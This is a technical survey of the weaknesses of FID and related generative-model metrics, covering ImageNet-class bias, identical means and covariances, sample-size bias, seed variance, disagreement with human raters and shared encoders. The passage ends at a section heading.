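### An encoder trained on 1,000 classes

ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 has to classify a portrait by something else in the picture, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues investigated how this affects FID. They computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated which parts of the added image most influenced FID. They showed the results as a heatmap for each added image.

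For generators trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the influential regions were mostly outside the face and tended to coincide with the object Inception-v3 had predicted. For generated cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the regions covered the animal much better, though some background objects still mattered. To check the heatmaps, the researchers added noise to either the most or the least influential half of each image. Noise in the most influential half raised FID more.

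If FID depends so heavily on these classes, a developer should be able to lower it by matching the proportion of seat belts in the real images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2, an image generator from NVIDIA, by changing only which of its images they scored. They counted how often each ImageNet class was Inception-v3's top prediction for 50,000 real images. Then they sampled generated images until each class had the same count as in the real set. Across five datasets, this lowered FID by 8 to 11 percent.

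The second experiment matched more than the top guess. The researchers generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights step by step to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities and allowing repeats. The table gives the results for faces, along with Fréchet distances computed with three held-out encoders, which played no part in selecting the images: ResNet-50 (another ImageNet classifier), SwAV (trained without labels) and CLIP. Only the percentages can be compared between rows.

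| Encoder used for scoring | Random images | Top class matched | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious in the images. But the images with the largest weights had visible defects about as often as those with the smallest. The distance also fell sharply when computed with the other ImageNet classifier, and hardly at all with CLIP, which was not trained to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

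Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that such changes exploit FID's "perceptual null space", the set of changes that alter FID without perceptibly altering the results. In linear algebra, the null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Here, the zero is the difference that a human viewer perceives. The perceptual null space is therefore an irrelevant sensitivity of FID rather than a blind spot, and the experiment suggests that it is large.

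The selection may have improved the images slightly. The CLIP-based distance fell by about 11 percent for cats and for places, though CLIP could also be sensitive to irrelevant features. Few developers would deliberately reweight their output like this, but a generator can gain the same advantage by accident if its training uses an ImageNet classifier, as happened with Projected FastGAN.

FID also depends on which copy of Inception-v3 is used. The same StyleGAN2 faces scored 5.30 with the official TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the version supplied with PyTorch, another software library, because the two have different weights. Images must also be resized to fit the network, and the resizing functions in common libraries introduce artefacts that change the score. If a developer compares their FID with a competitor's published score, the difference may therefore come from the software rather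 than the image generators.

### Different collections with the same mean and covariance

A perfect encoder would not fix the second problem. Take a fair coin that gives −1 or +1. Its mean is 0, and because both values have a square of 1, its variance is 1. A standard Gaussian also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is

(0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0

Yet about 68 percent of the Gaussian's values lie strictly between −1 and +1, and the coin never produces any of those values. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is about 0.40 when computed without the Gaussian assumption. An image generator that behaved like the coin would produce only two pictures and still get a perfect score.

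The same can happen with any number of dimensions. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution with some variation and a finite covariance shares its mean and covariance with a different distribution. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, independent coin flips, one for each axis and suitably scaled, have the same mean and covariance.

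Chen also tested this on embeddings of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One set of artificial embeddings formed two clusters but had the same mean and covariance as the real ones. With 25,000 embeddings per set, the artificial set had an FID of 2.00, and a second set of real photographs had one of 1.99.

Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their embeddings came close to those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for another 512 real photographs. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

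Real photographs score so badly here because the sample is small. Once their mean is subtracted, 512 embeddings can vary in at most 511 directions out of 2,048. In the other 1,537, the sample's variance is zero, whatever the true variance is. A second sample lacks variance in a different set of directions, so the two covariance matrices disagree even though the photographs come from the same source. *MIND* (2026) notes that the covariance estimate has this defect whenever there are no more images than dimensions. The table shows how the FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs fell in Chen's experiments as the sets grew.

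| Photographs in each set | FID between two real sets |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 512 | 76.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 |

The comparison with real photographs also favors the noise, because Chen adjusted the noise to fit the 512 reference photographs, while the other real photographs were an independent sample. The noise would probably lose most of its advantage against a new set of reference photographs. Its low FID also depends on a weakness of the encoder, since Inception-v3 should not give noise the embeddings of photographs. The experiment with two clusters of embeddings is better evidence about the mean and covariance alone. The noise still shows that a low FID does not guarantee recognizable pictures.

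### KID and ZID

The best-known alternative to FID is the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses the same embeddings but compares them pair by pair, with a similarity function called a kernel:

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

Here x and y are two embeddings, x · y is their dot product, and d is their number of dimensions, 2,048. KID is the average kernel value over pairs of real images, plus the average over pairs of generated images, minus twice the average over pairs of one real and one generated image. If the real and generated images have the same distribution, KID is zero on average.

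The cube determines which differences count. For embeddings with a single number, k(x, y) = x³y³ + 3x²y² + 3xy + 1, and averaging over the pairs gives

KID = 3(a₁ − b₁)² + 3(a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the averages of x, x² and x³ for the real images, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are those for the generated ones. The third power adds skewness, or lopsidedness, to what FID compares. Consider a loaded coin that gives 2 with a probability of 20 percent and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance 1, so its FID to a standard Gaussian is zero. But its cubes average 1.5 and the Gaussian's average 0, so the KID is 1.5² = 2.25. The fair coin still gets a KID of zero, because its cubes average 0 as well. It first differs from the Gaussian at the fourth power, where the averages are 1 and 3.

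KID's main advantage is that its estimate is unbiased. With few images it is noisy, but it is right on average. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was practically zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. KID does not solve the other problems. It was practically zero for Chen's optimized noise too, and reweighting StyleGAN2's faces to lower FID reduced KID by 87.5 percent.

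Chen's own proposal, ZID, adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recomputes both sums to find what values to expect if the labels made no difference. From the two sums it calculates two statistics. One is large when the images within each collection are more similar to one another than chance would explain. The other is far from zero when one collection is more tightly packed than the other, and its sign indicates which. ZID does this with three measures of similarity and combines the six statistics so that one extreme value is enough to produce a high score.

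The optimized noise had a ZID score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for the other real photographs, and none of 499 shuffles produced a score as high. The score's sign is useful for evaluating generators that lose variety. Diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step, have a guidance setting that controls how strongly they follow the requested class. Too little guidance produces diffuse, poor pictures, and too much produces repetitive ones. Both problems raise FID, but the sign of the ZID score can distinguish them.

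ZID depends on the same embeddings as FID, so it inherits the encoder's errors. Its scores are comparable only when the encoder, reference set and number of images are the same. It is also not the most sensitive test for every defect. In one of Chen's comparisons, the generated set was missing two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With 200 images per set, FID detected the difference in 93 percent of trials and ZID in 85 percent. Chen also used label shuffling to calibrate FID for this comparison, and developers could do the same with any distance they already use.

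### Scores that depend on the number of images

The bias that raised the scores of real photographs also affects generators. Suppose, in one dimension, that a generator's true mean is exactly right and its standard deviation is σ. The average of n generated samples will still miss the true mean by chance, with an average squared error of σ²/n. Because FID adds up squares, errors above and below the true mean do not cancel. Estimating the covariance adds many more errors of the same kind.

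Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that FID computed with N images is roughly

FID(N) = FID(∞) + K/N

where FID(∞) is the score for unlimited images and K depends on the generator. Using the same number of images for every generator is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same architecture, and the first scored better at some values of N and the second at others. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 dimensions in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the error, because the scores barely vary from one sample to the next.

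In the one-dimensional example, the bias grows with σ², so it raises FID less for a generator with less variety. Chen found a case of this with real embeddings, where moving 2,500 of them 10 percent closer to their mean, which makes them less varied, lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43. In trials that compared two losses of variety using 200 embeddings, FID gave the more severe loss the better score 73 percent of the time.

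Developers can remove most of the bias by extrapolating. Doubling N halves the bias K/N, so twice the score at 2N minus the score at N approximates FID(∞). Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 11.65 for StyleGAN2's faces with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 8.31 with 10,000 of each. The extrapolated score is 2 × 8.31 − 11.65 = 4.97. The ordinary score with 50,000 of each was 5.30, which still includes some bias.

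The formula with K/N is only approximate, and the smaller terms it leaves out matter more for longer embeddings. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the embeddings are Gaussian and the real distribution is known. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of images needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the embedding's length for ordinary FID, and with the power 1.5 for the extrapolation. They also developed a method for which it grows only in proportion to the length, and proved that no method can improve on that rate. In tests on seven ImageNet generators, ordinary FID was sometimes still noticeably too high with 300,000 images. A refined extrapolation was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the older one was with 50,000.

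The bias matters less when the generators are closely related. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) tested two sampling methods at four step counts each, and compared the FID from 25,000 images with the FID from 50,000 in all eight cases. Using the smaller sample raised FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and did not change the ranking. Papers usually advertise comparisons between different kinds of generator, for which the bias may differ enough to change the ranking.

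### Training the same model twice

Some of the randomness in a published FID comes from training the model, before it generates the images to be scored. Training starts from random weights, takes the data in random order and, for diffusion models, adds random noise at every step. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured the effect of this randomness by training 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a diffusion-type image generator, on ImageNet with identical settings but different random seeds. They generated ten sets of images from each copy.

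The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Scores from the same trained model had a standard deviation of 0.137, while the averages of the 25 models had a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. Many papers report an error bar from repeated sampling of one model, which covers only the variation within that model. Generating ten times as many sets would shrink that error bar but not the variation between training runs.

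Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. The noise added during training produced a standard deviation of 0.336, the starting weights 0.294, and the order of the data 0.221. When they fixed all three and retrained, only rounding differences between runs remained, and the standard deviation fell to 0.047.

Larger models and longer training did not eliminate the variation between runs. For four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between runs mostly stayed between 1 and 2 percent of the average FID. For the largest model, the best run needed one million steps to reach the score that the worst run reached after two million, so a developer who changed only the seed could have reported a doubling of training speed.

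Tuning the guidance setting separately for every run and every set of images reduced the relative variation from 1.26 to 0.67 percent. It also changed which runs ranked best, and eight of the 25 moved by at least five places. So a model chosen by its FID without guidance may not be the best one with guidance, which is how people normally use such models.

Dufour and colleagues advise developers to train several copies of a model and treat FID differences below about 2 percent as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient. If each run varies by 1.3 percent, the difference between two runs varies by √2 × 1.3, or about 1.8 percent, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2 percent in over a quarter of comparisons. Elsewhere the paper gives a stricter limit of 3 to 4 percent for single runs. All these figures come from one family of models on one dataset. The same networks' scores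 on six common measures all varied with the training seed, so replacing FID would not remove the need for repeated training.

### What FID remains useful for

None of these researchers recommends abandoning FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a very high FID is a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and that FID is dependable for tracking a training run as it converges. They add that a lower FID generally means better pictures when a developer changes only simple settings. This judgment is based partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, not on a controlled experiment. They advise caution when two generators differ in architecture or training method, because one may happen to reproduce seat belts and bow ties better. In that case, they recommend confirming the improvement with an encoder not trained on ImageNet.

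FID worked well in some of Chen's experiments. StyleGAN2 has a truncation setting that makes its faces more uniform. As Chen tightened it in three steps, the FID relative to untruncated output rose from a baseline of 5.97 to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89. When Chen varied a diffusion model's guidance, the same setting scored closest to real images on FID, KID and ZID.

Using FID to track a single model's progress may be less reliable for some kinds of data. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports a controlled study of how FID changed as sample quality improved on six datasets. FID tended to fall when the real images were similar to one another, but it could rise when they varied widely. Tests with other encoders and distances supported the same conclusion, so the effect is not specific to Inception-v3.

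## Where image metrics and human judges disagree

FID is useful only to the extent that it predicts what people think of the images, and few researchers have checked this with many people. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond FID* that studies comparing FID with human perception often use one to three raters or don't report the number. For a much larger comparison in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected about 207,000 judgments from 1,036 paid participants.

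### Telling real pictures from generated ones

Stein and colleagues tested 41 image generators, including diffusion models, GANs and several older or rarer types. Thirteen were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ faces and eight on LSUN-Bedroom.

Each participant judged pictures from a single generator. After 40 practice images, they labeled 200 more as "real" or "fake", one at a time and with no time limit. They knew that exactly half were real, saw the right answer after every choice, and earned a small bonus for each correct one. At least 25 people judged each generator. The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that a participant got wrong, averaged over participants. A generator whose pictures were indistinguishable from photographs would score 50 percent, because people could only guess.

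Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except the faces, where they did about as well as GANs. Yet their FID was often worse than that of other models. The table shows the human error rate, in percent, for six of the eleven ImageNet generators, along with the Fréchet distance (FD) that Stein and colleagues computed with DINOv2 in place of Inception-v3.

| Generator | Type | FID | FD with DINOv2 | Human error rate |
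|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 79 | 28.6 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 228 | 21.2 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 112 | 30.9 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6 |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 99 | 33.0 |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the eleven models but fooled people least often. The strongly guided version of DiT fooled them most often, even though it had the worst FID.

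### Diversity, rarity or the encoder

This could have happened even if FID was working properly. FID gets worse when a generator's pictures lack variety, and someone who judges one picture at a time can't notice that. Diffusion models might have produced realistic but repetitive pictures.

To test this, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains from the similarities between all pairs of embeddings. A hundred identical pictures score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common score 100. For 100 pictures of one ImageNet class, embedded with DINOv2, the average was 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for DiT and 5.6 for DiT with strong guidance. The guided model had lost most of its variety, so its poor FID was partly justified. But differences in diversity did not explain the other cases. GigaGAN's diversity was further from that of real photographs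 than most diffusion models' was, yet its FID was better than all but one of theirs.

Participants might also have mistaken unusual pictures for fakes, which would count against generators with more variety. Stein and colleagues compared how often people had called each of 2,000 real images per dataset fake with how rare the image was. They found no relationship for ImageNet or the faces. They found a weak one for the bedrooms, but it disappeared when they removed the 6 percent of "real" images that people most often called fake, some of which were computer renderings.

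That left the encoder. The next table, calculated from the published scores for all 41 generators, shows how well each distance's ranking of them matches human error rates. A value of 1 means that a better score always went with a higher human error rate, and 0 means no relationship.

| Dataset | Generators | Rank correlation, FID | Rank correlation, FD with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
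| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

On ImageNet and the bedrooms, changing the encoder turned a useless ranking into a good one. CIFAR-10 was easier, since its generators ranged from very poor to nearly perfect. On faces, DINOv2 ranked the generators no better than Inception-v3, although Stein and colleagues write that it "solves the discrepancy with human evaluators". The diffusion model with the best DINOv2 distance on faces (227) had a human error rate of 18.6 percent, while a GAN called InsGen had a distance of 436 and an error rate of 25.5 percent. With only nine generators, a correlation of 0.4 is very uncertain, but there is no sign of an improvement.

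Changing the distance made much less difference than changing the encoder. For a given encoder, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators in essentially the same order. The mathematical defects described in the previous section did not cause the metrics' disagreement with human judges in this study.

Using DINOv2 also changes how much variety affects the score. The strongly guided DiT scored second-best of the eleven ImageNet generators with DINOv2, although its images in each class had little more than a third of the variety of real photographs. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred distance emphasizes realism more than diversity. A developer who needs varied images, for example as synthetic training data, may find FID's harsher score for this model more useful.

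### What different encoders respond to

Stein and colleagues also repeated the heatmap experiment from the previous section with eight encoders, to see which parts of a picture most affected each one's Fréchet distance. Inception-v3's distance again depended mainly on the object it had classified, even in ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on far more classes, had the same weakness, so using a better classifier does not solve the problem.

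The encoders trained without class labels differed widely in which parts of an image they responded to. SwAV and SimCLR often missed important parts. CLIP concentrated on a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips of a face or the bed in a bedroom, probably because it learned from captions. MAE and the similarly trained data2vec responded to textures and shapes across the image but less to the main subject. DINOv2 usually covered the whole scene as well as its important objects, so Stein and colleagues considered it the best choice.

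That judgment rests partly on looking at heatmaps, but two measurements support the claim that the encoders differ. The first compared the encoders with people's choices of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. MAE and data2vec agreed with people most often, and SimCLR least often, as one might expect because it is trained to ignore alterations. The second measured the variety within each class. MAE and data2vec gave scores similar to those from comparing raw pixels, while CLIP's scores were closer to Inception-v3's.

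An encoder's size also affects how well the metric matches human judgment. The Fréchet distance agreed with people much less well when computed with a small CLIP model, which earlier work had recommended, than with a larger CLIP. The same was true of the smallest DINOv2. Larger encoders are slower. On one graphics card, embedding 50,000 images took about 4 minutes with the second-smallest DINOv2, 15 minutes with the one Stein and colleagues recommend, and 85 minutes with the largest. They suggest using the second-smallest model during development and the recommended one for final scores.

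### Text-to-image models

These generators produced images of a fixed set of classes or a single subject. Developers of text-to-image models have met the same problem. *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023) compares Stability AI's model of that name with two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Users clearly preferred SDXL's images, but it had the worst FID of the three.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Pick-a-Pic*, a collection of people's choices between two images generated from their own prompts. When they ranked models on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the ranking by FID had a correlation of −0.90 with the ranking by human preference, meaning the models people liked best tended to have the worst FID. The correlation was 0.92 for a CLIP-based score trained on people's choices.

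People in these comparisons, though, chose the picture they liked, not the one that looked real. Users may like vivid, polished images that look nothing like the snapshots in COCO. A high FID would then correctly reflect a difference between the generated images and COCO, but it would be a difference users wanted. Strong guidance produces a similar conflict, as it did for DiT.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues tried to remove differences of taste and content from the comparison. They took Muse, a Google text-to-image model that refines each picture in steps, and made a worse version by stopping the refinement early. Both versions used the same prompts and random seeds, so their pictures had the same content and differed mainly in quality. Three raters compared each of 1,633 pairs, and the full version won 92.5 percent of the comparisons, but its FID was worse (21.40,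 against 18.42 for the version stopped early).

They proposed a replacement called CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings and the same three averages as KID, but with a different kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is 10, and the score is multiplied by 1,000 for readability. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In theory, it can therefore distinguish the fair coin in the previous section from a Gaussian, which neither FID nor KID can do. CMMD gave the full Muse the better score, 0.721 against 0.951.

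CMMD also did better in three further tests:

- As Muse refined its pictures over eight steps, CMMD improved at every step while FID got worse. In the last few of Stable Diffusion's 100 steps, CMMD kept improving, but FID worsened in the final two.
- Jayasumana and colleagues encoded Muse's pictures as tokens (codes for small areas), replaced a fifth of the tokens at random and turned them back into pictures. The damage was obvious, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.
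- FID needed more than 20,000 images to give a stable value for Stable Diffusion, and CMMD gave consistent values with far fewer.

The tests changed the encoder and the distance together, so they don't show directly which one helped. The encoder probably accounts for most of the improvement, because KID also uses a kernel but keeps Inception-v3, and like FID it gave the stopped version of Muse a better score than the full one. The new kernel may add very little. If CMMD compares CLIP embeddings normalized to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is at most 4, and with σ = 10 the kernel only varies between 0.98 and 1. Over that range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so the score depends on little more than the squared difference between the two means.

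The human evidence for CMMD is also narrow, because all 1,633 comparisons involve the same two models, one of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. CMMD uses CLIP embeddings, so it should be poor at detecting differences that CLIP doesn't capture well, such as a generator drawing too many objects facing left.

FID on one task can also be a poor guide to performance on another, and a better encoder would not fix this. In *DiffusionBench*, Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained 21 generator designs twice, once to draw ImageNet classes and once to draw pictures from text. The correlations between ImageNet FID and scores on three text-to-image benchmarks ranged from −0.38 to −0.58. Negative correlations are expected, because a lower FID is better and a higher benchmark score is better, but these are too weak to choose a design by. The benchmarks mostly test whether a picture matches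 its prompt, which ImageNet FID was not meant to predict.

### Faces with glasses

The 2026 study by Nierula and colleagues is smaller, but its results are more favorable to FID. They trained one face-generating GAN and saved 24 versions of it as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants viewed 30 faces from each version and 720 real photographs. They saw each image for about a third of a second and judged whether it was real.

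People took the faces for real more often when the FID was lower. In the fitted statistical model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27 percent. People also rejected faces from the worse versions faster. This agrees with the view of experienced developers, mentioned in the previous section, that FID works well for following a single training run.

Nierula and colleagues looked at individual faces on which FID and the participants disagreed. Badly drawn glasses or strange skin made people reject faces from versions with a good FID, while well-drawn glasses made faces from weaker versions more convincing. They call these systematic blind spots of FID, but the evidence for this is limited. FID describes a whole set of images, and each face was given the score of the version that produced it. Even a good version will produce some bad glasses, so one unconvincing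 face doesn't show that the score for the set is wrong. A better test would compare sets of faces that differ only in how well the glasses are drawn. The participants also disagreed a good deal with one another, with an agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When the scoring encoder also helped train the generator

All these comparisons assume that the encoder played no part in training the generator. Generators increasingly learn from pretrained encoders, and a score from the same encoder, or a closely related one, may overstate the quality of their images.

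Projected FastGAN is the clearest demonstrated case of FID disagreeing with human judges. In a GAN, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN on faces and compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had similar FID and variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. A Fréchet distance computed with CLIP, which wasn't used to train either model, was about 40 percent lower for StyleGAN2. An earlier study by Projected FastGAN's developers had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. FID uses features from Inception-v3, a different network from EfficientNet, so their shared training on the ImageNet classes was enough to make FID misleading.

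Results from Stein and colleagues support the same conclusion. On faces, their version of Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2-ADA (3.46 against 5.30), but its images fooled people much less often (12.0 percent against 21.5). On bedrooms, two projected GANs had two of the three best FIDs among the eight generators (1.79 and 2.23) but the two lowest human error rates. StyleGAN-XL, which had the lowest human error rate on ImageNet, also used ImageNet-trained networks. Stein and colleagues conclude that evaluation with Inception-v3 is unfair to diffusion models, but part of the gap probably arises because FID overrated some GANs.

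A shared encoder does not always inflate the score. In *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models*, Muckley, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) used VGG, another ImageNet classifier, to train an image compression method. Aware of the problem, they recomputed their results with SwAV, and their method still beat its competitor at every compression level. SwAV learned from ImageNet's pictures without the labels, so it is not fully independent, but the check ruled out the most obvious explanation for the gain.

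For newer diffusion models, this encoder is usually DINOv2, the proposed replacement for Inception-v3. A technique called REPA (representation alignment) adds a second training goal. While the generator learns to remove noise from a picture, it also learns to match its internal values at an early layer to DINOv2's features for the clean picture, patch by patch. *PixelDiT* (2025) reports that REPA lowered FID from 6.58 to 2.36 after 80 passes through ImageNet, and from 4.33 to 1.97 after 160.

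Representation autoencoders go further by training the generator to produce a pretrained encoder's features directly. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, made by a network trained only for compression, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the compressing network with a pretrained encoder, by default DINOv2. A Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 then compares almost the same features the generator learned to produce, after they have been decoded into pixels and encoded again.

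We would therefore expect these generators to do suspiciously well on DINOv2, and scores published by Leng and colleagues allow a partial check. They trained the same generator on different compressed representations and scored each version with five encoders. Each score is a ratio defined in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Fréchet distances to train generators. The ratio divides the distance between the generated images and ImageNet's training images by the distance between real validation images and the same training images. A score of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training images as the validation images are.

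| Representation used by the generator | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.22 | 2.20 | 3.26 | 6.19 | 7.76 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.59 | 3.01 | 7.33 | 10.61 | 11.38 |
| FLUX.2's compressor | 0.89 | 1.07 | 4.32 | 3.90 | 10.75 |
| Stable Diffusion's compressor | 1.38 | 1.92 | 7.71 | 6.94 | 19.15 |

The generator built on DINOv2 scored better than the one built on FLUX.2's compressor when the distance was measured with DINOv2, but clearly worse when it was measured with Inception-v3, ConvNeXt or MAE. This reversal is consistent with DINOv2 inflating the score of a generator built on it.

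Other numbers in the table are evidence against it. The DINOv2-based generator also scored best on SigLIP, which wasn't used in its training, so it may really be better at whatever DINOv2 and SigLIP both measure. The generator built on SigLIP 2 had a worse SigLIP score than the DINOv2 and FLUX.2 versions, even though SigLIP is from the same model family. Leng and colleagues also point out that nobody outside the company knows how FLUX.2's compressor was trained, so it may not be a neutral comparison.

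REPA's benefits may also be real. *PixelDiT* measured them with Inception-v3, which REPA does not use, although ImageNet influenced the choice of DINOv2's training data too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a review of research on how networks represent their inputs, cites a comparison of 27 encoders used with REPA. Image quality depended much more on how an encoder related the parts of a picture to one another than on how well its features worked for classification. If the gains came mainly from leaked class information, one would expect the opposite. The same review reports that diffusion models trained without REPA also become more similar to DINOv2 as they grow and train longer.

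It is therefore reasonable to suspect that DINOv2 scores are inflated, though this has not been established as it has for Projected FastGAN. To settle the question, someone would have to compare two generators that have the same DINOv2 distance, only one of which learned from DINOv2, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did for ImageNet classifiers. If people found the one that had learned from DINOv2 less realistic, its score would be inflated.

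Averaging over several encoders reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues proposed such an average because FID had stopped being informative for the best generators. ImageNet's real validation images have an FID of 1.68 against its training images, and many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, although people can still easily tell their pictures from photographs. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports record results on FID and on an average over six encoders. These results are easier to interpret if the developers also publish each encoder's score and state which encoders they used in training.

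### Video and sound

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies FID's formula to embeddings of short clips. The usual encoder is I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos. Many actions are recognisable from a single frame, as when a swimming pool suggests swimming. The encoder can therefore often recognise actions without representing movement accurately.

In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024), Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues badly distorted the movement in videos while largely preserving the quality of individual frames, and FVD rose only slightly. They also generated many videos with no movement at all and, by choosing carefully among them, lowered FVD drastically. This is the video equivalent of reweighting StyleGAN2's faces. Embeddings from a self-supervised video encoder were less biased towards the quality of single frames, much as DINOv2 was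 an improvement for images.

For sound, developers use the Fréchet Audio Distance. Its original encoder, VGGish, learned to classify the sounds in YouTube videos, so it is better suited to telling a dog from a siren than to judging a melody. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) tested the distance with several encoders against listeners' ratings of music. Some encoders matched the ratings better than others, and VGGish was a poor choice. The reference recordings mattered too, because a generator that produces clean sound cannot score well against a set full of noisy recordings. As with FID, small samples biased the scores, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of recordings reduced the bias.

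Shared encoders may be a problem here too. CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, is a common alternative to VGGish, and some sound generators, such as AudioLDM, take CLAP embeddings as input during training.

### What human raters miss

People are the standard for all these comparisons, but their answers depend on how researchers ask. In the study by Stein and colleagues, every ImageNet participant saw real photographs from the same pool of 2,000. Participants called 14.5 percent of the photographs fake when comparing them with StyleGAN-XL's pictures, and 32.9 percent when comparing them with the better fakes from the strongly guided DiT. The error rate counts both real photographs called fake and generated pictures called real, so it measures how hard the whole task was rather than how convincing the fakes were on their own.

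Human error rate also does not measure variety. A generator that could produce only one perfect picture of each ImageNet class would do very well, as long as each participant rarely saw the same picture twice. A generator that copied its training images would also do well, since a copy of a photograph looks exactly as real as the photograph. The Fréchet distance does not penalize copying either, and a random sample of training images would get a nearly perfect score.

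Stein and colleagues therefore searched for copies directly. For each generated image, they found the nearest training image by comparing pixels, then divided the distance by the typical distance between that training image and its own nearest neighbours. They needed this correction because plain pictures, such as a bird against a blue sky, are close to many others. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had reproduced some training images exactly. On the other three datasets, the search found no conclusive pixel-level copies, but some generated images closely resembled particular training images. Fewer than 0.5 percent of DiT's images did.

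The search takes a lot of manual work because its settings need adjusting for each dataset. Several automatic measures of memorization use embeddings instead. Stein and colleagues checked two of them by replacing the training images with test images, which the generators had never seen. The scores hardly changed, so the measures were mostly responding to something other than copying. In a small artificial example, one of the two, the C_T score, strongly indicated memorization in a model that had copied nothing but produced too little variety.

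## What happens when a generator is trained on the metric

Projected FastGAN got a misleading FID because its training used an ImageNet classifier. A developer can also make the Fréchet distance itself the training goal, as Yang and colleagues did in April 2026 with FD-loss. Several teams have since adapted the method.

### Statistics from many images, gradients from few

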